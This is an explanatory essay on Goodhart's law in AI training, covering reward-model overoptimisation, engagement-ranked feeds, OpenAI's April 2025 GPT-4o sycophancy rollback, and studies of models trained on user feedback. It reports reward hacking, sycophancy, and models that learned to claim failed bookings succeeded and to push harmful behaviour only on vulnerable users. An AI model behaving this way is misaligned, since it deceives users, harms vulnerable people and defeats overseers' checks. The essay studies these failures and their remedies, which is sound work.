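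In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The two that matter most for reward models are selecting for errors in the score and moving outside the range of answers in which score and quality were correlated.

### Selecting for error

Suppose a score *S* is the true value *V* plus an independent error *E* that averages zero, and both follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the average true value of answers with score *s*:

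$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Here μ is the average value. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. The score overstates every gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, however hard we select.

That guarantee can fail when errors are occasionally very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values, score and value become negatively correlated among the top scores.

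A simpler invented case shows how more selection can do harm. The answers' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores every answer exactly, except that one answer in a thousand triggers a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. The correlation between score and true value is still 0.95.

| Answers to choose from | True value of the top scorer | With an exact score |
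|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 3.24 |

A group of a hundred answers usually doesn't contain the flaw, but a group of a thousand contains it 63% of the time, and the flawed answer is then chosen regardless of its quality.

### Leaving the range

Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data always favour the longer answer. The model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, past the point where extra words help. *Embedded Agency* points out that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting more votes on the same kinds of answers reduces ordinary errors but gives no evidence about other kinds.

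The other two mechanisms are that the score rewards a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, and that the system actively manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the score this way.

### What happens to an attribute the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied scores that leave something out altogether. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the system's score depends on only some of them. They assume that:

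- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the score rises with every attribute it counts.
- Resources are limited, so once they run out, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The system keeps going until the score is as high as it can be, or grows without limit.

If the optimisation converges, every attribute the score omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could score higher by lowering it further and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the score includes.

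A second theorem gives the condition under which ending at the floor is a disaster. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any given utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set.) Then, for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation ends below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. When the condition holds, the reason is typically diminishing returns.

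Suppose a system has 12 units to divide among three attributes, and no attribute's share can fall below 0.2. True value is the sum of the logarithms of the three shares, but the proxy counts only the first two attributes. The system starts with 2 units in each attribute and 6 unallocated.

| Stage | Shares | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 2 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Spare units spent | 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
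| Proxy maximised | 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| Best possible (even split) | 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. Once the spare units are gone, the proxy gains another 0.33 points while the true value falls by 1.97, ending below where it started. With a floor of 1, the final true value would be 3.41, and with a floor of 0.01 it would be −1.02. If true value were just the total number of units, every full split would have a true value of 12, and the omission would not reduce it.

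The theorem therefore applies to a chatbot only to the extent that the qualities of an answer compete with each other. Correctness and clarity often don't compete, but completeness and brevity do. For example, the medical rubrics that rewarded coverage led to longer and less relevant answers.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to improve

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher proxy score can never mean a lower true reward. Write *J* for a policy's average reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

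$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, this second proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

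Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost everywhere. If a set of policies includes all small adjustments to the probabilities of some policy in it, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action, so unless two rewards rank all the policies alike, some small shift in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't avoid the problem.

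Training a language model adjusts probabilities continuously, so the theorem covers it. But when a developer only chooses from a finite list of trained models, such as ten, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking.

The definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never encounter the bad pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker standard, under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. In the example with 12 units, the fall from 2.08 to 1.94 counts as hacking. With a floor of 1, the final value of 3.41 would not count, although it is below the 3.91 reached earlier.

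### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Neither theorem predicts how soon the damage appears in practice. Gao and colleagues measured this with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters in place of human voters, because human votes were too expensive. The gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

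With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. (This β is not the KL penalty.) The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero at a divergence of 25. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the value of *d* where it occurs.

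Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000. They link α partly to selecting for error, which makes gains smaller than the proxy indicates. They link β mostly to leaving the range where the proxy is reliable, which makes the gold score fall. Larger reward models had a lower β. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

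Overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits results from methods that train a policy directly on preferences, though a quadratic curve in *d* fits about as well.

### What newer models do

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the gold-model design with small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained for 600 steps with an ordinary KL penalty (β = 0.005), and put the proxy and gold scores on one scale to find how much of the proxy gain was not real:

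$$1-\frac{\Delta\,\text{gold}}{\Delta\,\text{proxy}}$$

This share was between 41% and 66% at the end. Unlike in 2022, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run the score peaked at step 370 and stayed flat, while the unreal share of the gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

A flat average can hide large changes. Wang and colleagues also asked the policies ordinary factual questions, and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist:

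| Policy | Reward model | Correct | No answer | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The first two percentages concern the ordinary questions and the last one the invented subjects. Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently, and the policies learned to make them up. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and the policies learned to explain how to look an answer up instead of giving it. The prompts used for the gold average rarely had false premises or unanswerable questions, which may partly explain why that average stayed flat.

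The amount of preference data also limits how much optimisation a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the mean. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%, and allowing more divergence than log *M* risks optimising the proxy's errors.

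Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, far more than curves proportional to *M* or its square root. For the smallest proxy, log *M* alone did about as well. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they haven't shown that the law holds when a policy is trained. All of these studies also use a model in place of people, so they can't measure anything that people value but the gold model misses.

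### What the remedies can catch

| Remedy | Selecting for error | Leaving the range | Omitted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, early stopping | Limits all selection, good and bad | Keeps the policy near familiar answers | Limits the loss |
| Averaging reward models | Cancels errors that differ between them | Helps if they fail differently | No help if all omit it |
| Uncertainty penalty | Lowers scores they disagree on | Flags answers they extrapolate differently | No help if all omit it |
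| Refreshed feedback | Corrects errors the policy now exploits | Adds votes on the new answers | Helps if voters notice the loss |

**KL penalties and early stopping.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty for their plateau. The gold score fell more with a looser penalty, but that was in a single exploratory run.

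Neither method protects an attribute that a policy can drop with only a small change. If half of the reference model's answers leave out a warning, a policy that always leaves it out diverges from the reference model by only log 2, or 0.69. Early stopping also needs a trusted measure of quality to determine when to stop, because the proxy is still rising at that point. In the example with 12 units, the best point to stop is at 5, 5 and 2, but it can't be identified from the proxy.

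An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and takes the average or the minimum. Suppose the true value has a variance of 1, and each model's error also has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging five models leaves an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. The share of a gain in score that comes from true value then rises from 50% to 62.5%. Adding more models can't raise it above 66.7%, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reward models with the same pretraining did make correlated errors.

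An uncertainty penalty subtracts a measure of the models' disagreement from their average score. If five models score an ordinary answer between 1.9 and 2.1 and a strange one 5, 1, 4, 0 and 5, the strange answer has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.0. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average reverses the order, leaving the strange answer at about 0.9 and the ordinary one at about 1.9. The penalty would also lower the score of an answer that is unusual because it is excellent.

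An ensemble can't supply an attribute that all its members omit. Suppose every model counts only the first two attributes in the 12-unit example, each with its own positive weights. Moving from 5, 5 and 2 to 5.9, 5.9 and 0.2 raises every model's score, so it also raises their average and their minimum. The average still depends on only two of the three attributes, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies. An uncertainty penalty may slow this shift, but losing the third attribute doesn't change any model's score, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

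Wang and colleagues' two reward models shared such a gap. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both models scored responses that accepted it about the same as responses that didn't (the differences ranged from −0.21 to +0.18 standard deviations). But the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 lower for the responses that accepted the wrong answer.

**Editing the reward model.** Developers can also penalise a feature they have seen the policy exploit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, show that the effect on a feature *k* is roughly proportional to

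$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_k,\Delta r)$$

where *f_k* is the amount of the feature in an answer, Δ*r* is the change the edit makes to that answer's score, and the covariance is over answers to the same prompt. A feature can therefore grow although nobody meant to reward it, if it tends to occur in answers whose scores the edit raised.

They tested this with eight edited reward models that changed the scores for headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Two of the edits, which lowered the score for headers and raised it for summaries, made length run away, and 48% and 30% of answers hit the length limit. For the other six, forecasts made before training explained 82% of the changes in formatting and length after 200 steps. The same method correctly ranked the edits by how much unreal gain they produced in the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. A short trial run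 can therefore favour the wrong edit. (For three ordinary upgrades of the reward model, the order held.)

**Refreshed feedback.** Collecting new votes on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model brings those answers back into range. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for RL, covering a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds instead of one adds

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

to the gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they did not test. The α part of the formula doesn't change, so refreshing doesn't remove ordinary selection for error.

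Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that regular updates can restore an omitted attribute. At each update, the person makes the score count whichever attributes matter most. At 5, 5 and 2, another unit of the third attribute is worth about 2.2 times as much as another unit of the first, so the score should count the third. Improvement is guaranteed if the system changes the world slowly enough between updates and wastes no resources. But the person has to know that the third attribute exists and see how far it has fallen. Someone choosing between two fluent answers may not notice that both have invented their sources.

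A better judge can account for some of what voters miss. Wang and colleagues sent a share of the answers to the gold models during training. For those answers, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the gap between the two was large. With the average penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with heavy penalties were barely better than no checks. Checking suspicious answers worked no better than checking answers at random. It also gave the policy a threshold to stay under, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below it.

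## User approval and engagement as objectives in deployed products

A company with millions of users can collect judgements from their clicks, the time they spend and the thumbs-up buttons they press. This feedback is free, keeps arriving after launch and comes from the people who use the product. Social media feeds relied on it long before chatbots did, and X (formerly Twitter) has published part of its ranking formula.

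### How a feed scores posts

For each post it could show, a feed's ranking system predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

$$\text{score}(\text{post})=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid\text{user},\text{post})$$

Here *a* is an action and *w_a* is its weight. This is a weighted sum again, with predicted actions in place of reward terms.

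In the weights that Twitter first released in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply counted the same whether the person agreed, asked a question or was angry. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 0.5% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of getting an answer. If a retweet is worth 1, the photo scores 0.31. An inflammatory post with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of an answered reply scores 1.58, about five times as much, although the user is only a fifth as likely to like it.

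Facebook had a similar problem with emoji reactions. According to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in 2021, Facebook began in 2017 to count each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It later cut the angry face's weight in steps, to zero in September 2020. No single weight suits every case, because an angry face can mean either that the reader is glad to know about an outrage or that the post itself is outrageous.

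Twitter's 2023 formula also had a large negative weight for predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, welcomed this because it lets people teach the feed what they don't want. But the weight has little effect on a post's score when the predicted chance of a negative click is small. If that chance never exceeds 0.1%, a weight of −75 lowers the score by at most 0.075, while replies alone add 0.81 to the score of the inflammatory post.

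X has since replaced this system with one that ranks posts using a model derived from Grok, its sister company's language model (xAI, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, 2026). The May 2026 version of the code listed 22 predicted signals but not their weights, according to a walkthrough by nisalrenuja (2026). X published its ranking and filtering code again in August (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, 2026). That version gives a like a weight of 0.5 and each second of predicted viewing a weight of 0.004, according to the blog analysis *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A 10% chance of a like therefore adds as much to a post's score as 12.5 seconds of expected viewing. Five adjustments then change the score, so the weights alone don't determine what people see.

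### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

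Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and reported, for each one, which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side. Comparing the two feeds separates the algorithm's effect from people's choices about whom to follow.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings:

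| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement algorithm picked, but they wanted the political tweets it picked less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. A developer who looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

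Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from people's stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the top ten of about twenty. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

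When tweets had equal stated-preference scores, ranking the one less hostile to the other side higher, instead of choosing at random, greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This is a lexicographic order, with stated preference first and hostility second. The second criterion had a real effect because a three-point scale produces many ties.

These re-ranked feeds were exploratory, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half the tweets in them. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at only one moment.

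Evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the feed had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports a later experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. It suggests that switching on the algorithmic feed may make political opinions more conservative, and that the shift persists after people return to a chronological feed. If so, the feed changes some of the preferences it then measures.

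### Why more click data doesn't settle the question

People can do more of something than they want to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. A host who judges only by the guest's behaviour will bring more, which would be right if the bowl held salad but is wrong for the chips.

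Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a considered self. The user sees items one at a time. After each one, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*, and once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further items. But each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item whether or not the considered self wants to. They call *p* the content's moreishness. Each item the considered self wants is worth *v* on average, and viewing any item means giving up *W*, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.

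The considered self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Impulse then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a cost of *W*. This gives the expected session length *T* and the expected net benefit *S*:

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The considered self also decides whether to visit at all, so the user stays away if *S* would be negative. In this invented example, *v* is 3 and *W* is 1:

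| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The changes in the second and third rows produce the same average session length, but one makes the user much better off and the other makes them worse off. If a platform kept raising *p*, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

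A platform couldn't tell which kind of content it has by collecting more data on session lengths, because in this model swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. With *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.6, the average session has 6.5 items and the user gains 8.5. Swapping the two values reduces the user's gain to 1.

A small survey could distinguish the two pairs of values, because a 20-item session leaves the user about 31 units better off on average under the first and about 8 units worse off under the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, for long enough sessions, the benefit grows with length if *q* is greater than *p* and shrinks if *p* is greater than *q*. They suggest using surveys to find out whether engagement is a trustworthy target and, if it is, relying on click data, which is far more plentiful.

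Engagement is a good target when nothing on the platform strongly tempts people to keep consuming and all items are about equally valuable. The first condition alone isn't enough, because people may also stay longer when a task takes longer. For example, someone can spend an hour on a series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered their question.

The platform in the model only wants to make its users happy, but it fails because it infers what they want from what they do. The model treats the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a value judgement. Milli and colleagues' results also suggest that considered preferences have problems, since people who said what they wanted to see chose fewer tweets from the other political side.

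### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can train chat assistants directly on user approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

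A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

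Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An invented example shows how the changes could still favour flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.5 above a flattering one, and two separate changes each move the total by 0.3 towards the flattering reply. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.2, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. OpenAI didn't publish its weights or the results of removing each change, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

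Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the user trial and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well. The new reward signal had the same blind spot, much as all the reward models in an ensemble can omit the same attribute.

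After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

### Training a model on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if a company kept optimising for thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI's account can't show. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and later repeated the experiment with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

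In each round, the researchers labelled conversations with especially high ratings as good and those with especially low ratings as bad. They trained the model on these labels with an algorithm called KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation rather than comparisons between pairs. They then collected conversations with the updated model for the next round.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
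|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and push the user towards it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

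These behaviours emerged within a few rounds, which isn't very surprising because all the simulated users in this first experiment rewarded them. In a second experiment, using the therapy-style chats, only 2% of users rewarded them, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from clues in their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

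Suppose a reply earns 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 0.98 on average, and one that encourages everyone earns 0.02. A model that tells the users apart and replies accordingly earns 1.00. The best policy therefore treats the vulnerable users differently however few they are, as long as the model can identify them. This raises the average by only 0.02 over giving everyone sound advice, so someone monitoring overall satisfaction would hardly notice.

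Standard tests didn't detect it either. With 2% of users rewarding harm, the trained model scored the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. These benchmarks didn't contain the clues that triggered the behaviour.

The users were simulated, and their descriptions made the vulnerable ones fairly easy to spot, though the effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. The models are small and date from 2024. The experiment shows what a model can learn from this kind of reward, but not how often this happens in real products.

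### People rate affirming advice more highly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether real users reward sycophancy. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only responses that clearly took a side.

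On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the rate for the 11 models they tested was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, because their chart shows the difference from the human rate. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users described harmful acts such as deception or forging a signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

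Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dilemma in which Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read either an affirming reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming version on scales from 1 to 7:

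| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first study | Imagined conflict, second study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated affirming replies higher than critical ones, although the affirming replies left them less willing to apologise or put things right. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. The effect on their judgement didn't change when the reply was made warmer or more neutral, or when they were told that it came from an AI or a person, although they trusted it more when they thought a person had written it.

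Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments compared ratings between groups and did not ask anyone to choose between replies. They also had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. This matters little for training, because critical replies get lower scores either way. A stronger reservation is that some participants in the third experiment may really have been in the right, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, as they explain in a 2025 preprint of the study. That experiment also measured what participants intended to do about the conflict, not what they did.

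A modest preference for affirmation can have a large effect after training. Suppose 55% of users prefer an affirming reply to a critical one. The Bradley–Terry score gap is then log(55/45), or 0.20. If the reference model writes each reply half the time and the penalty constant β is 0.05, the best policy gives the affirming reply 98% of the time.

### Better ways to ask

Developers could ask for approval later instead of immediately. In Williams and colleagues' booking example, a user who receives a false confirmation gives a good rating that day, but would give a poor one after the travel date. A delayed rating wouldn't catch a model that talked the user out of the trip, because that user never discovers a missing booking and may remember the advice as sensible.

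Delaying the rating might not help with personal advice either. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the models only echoed their views. People who leave a conversation convinced that they were right in a dispute may still approve of the conversation a week later. Asking about outcomes, such as whether they have made up with the other person, would tell the developer more than a second satisfaction rating. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers optimise for longer-term social outcomes, but they didn't test a way to do it.

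Return visits have a similar weakness. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's considered self decides whether to visit, so the number of people who come back is some evidence of whether the product is good for them. But sycophancy made Cheng and colleagues' participants about 13% more willing to come back. The considered self can also be mistaken about what is good for it, which the model doesn't account for.

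Developers can also combine approval with other signals. OpenAI's primary reward signal restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened its influence, which is a general risk with weighted sums. A veto should be harder to dilute, and Williams and colleagues tested one by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter mostly missed this because a remark about bad weather at the destination looks harmless.

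Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix helped less. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats barely decreased, although the model's benchmark scores improved. A developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

### Why keep user feedback at all

The simplest remedy would be to train on paid annotators' judgments instead of users' approval. A model would then find it harder to target individuals, because it usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. But Williams and colleagues point out that annotators can also be exploited, since they miss things and have limited time. Annotators also don't know whether the code ran on the user's machine or whether the recipe suited the user's family.

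Companies also use user feedback to find faults that they didn't think to test for. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that showed within days that the April update was a mistake. The same kind of feedback had probably helped to cause the problem during training, when an algorithm used it to adjust the model automatically. After the launch, people examined the feedback alongside other evidence and asked what had gone wrong.

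Even a thumbs-down needs this kind of interpretation. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted that the booking had failed. The booking tool was at fault, but a model trained on those ratings learns to hide the failure.

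## Ranking models by votes and composite scores

Developers and customers also need to compare finished models, and the usual methods follow the same steps as reward training. People or programs judge answers, one formula turns the judgements into numbers, and another combines the numbers into a ranking. Companies use these rankings to decide which version of a model to release, so a ranking can become a target just as a reward can.

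### From votes to ratings

The best-known voting leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took the name Arena in January 2026. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one, and only then learns which models wrote them. Votes cast while the models' names are visible don't count. Since May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from one-to-one chat sessions, 10% of which Arena turns into contests between two random models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

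The test questions are therefore whatever visitors ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, say its users are disproportionately software developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and stretches the scores onto the scale that chess players use:

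$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A gap of 1 between two Bradley–Terry scores becomes about 174 rating points. The gap between two ratings converts into a win rate as follows:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

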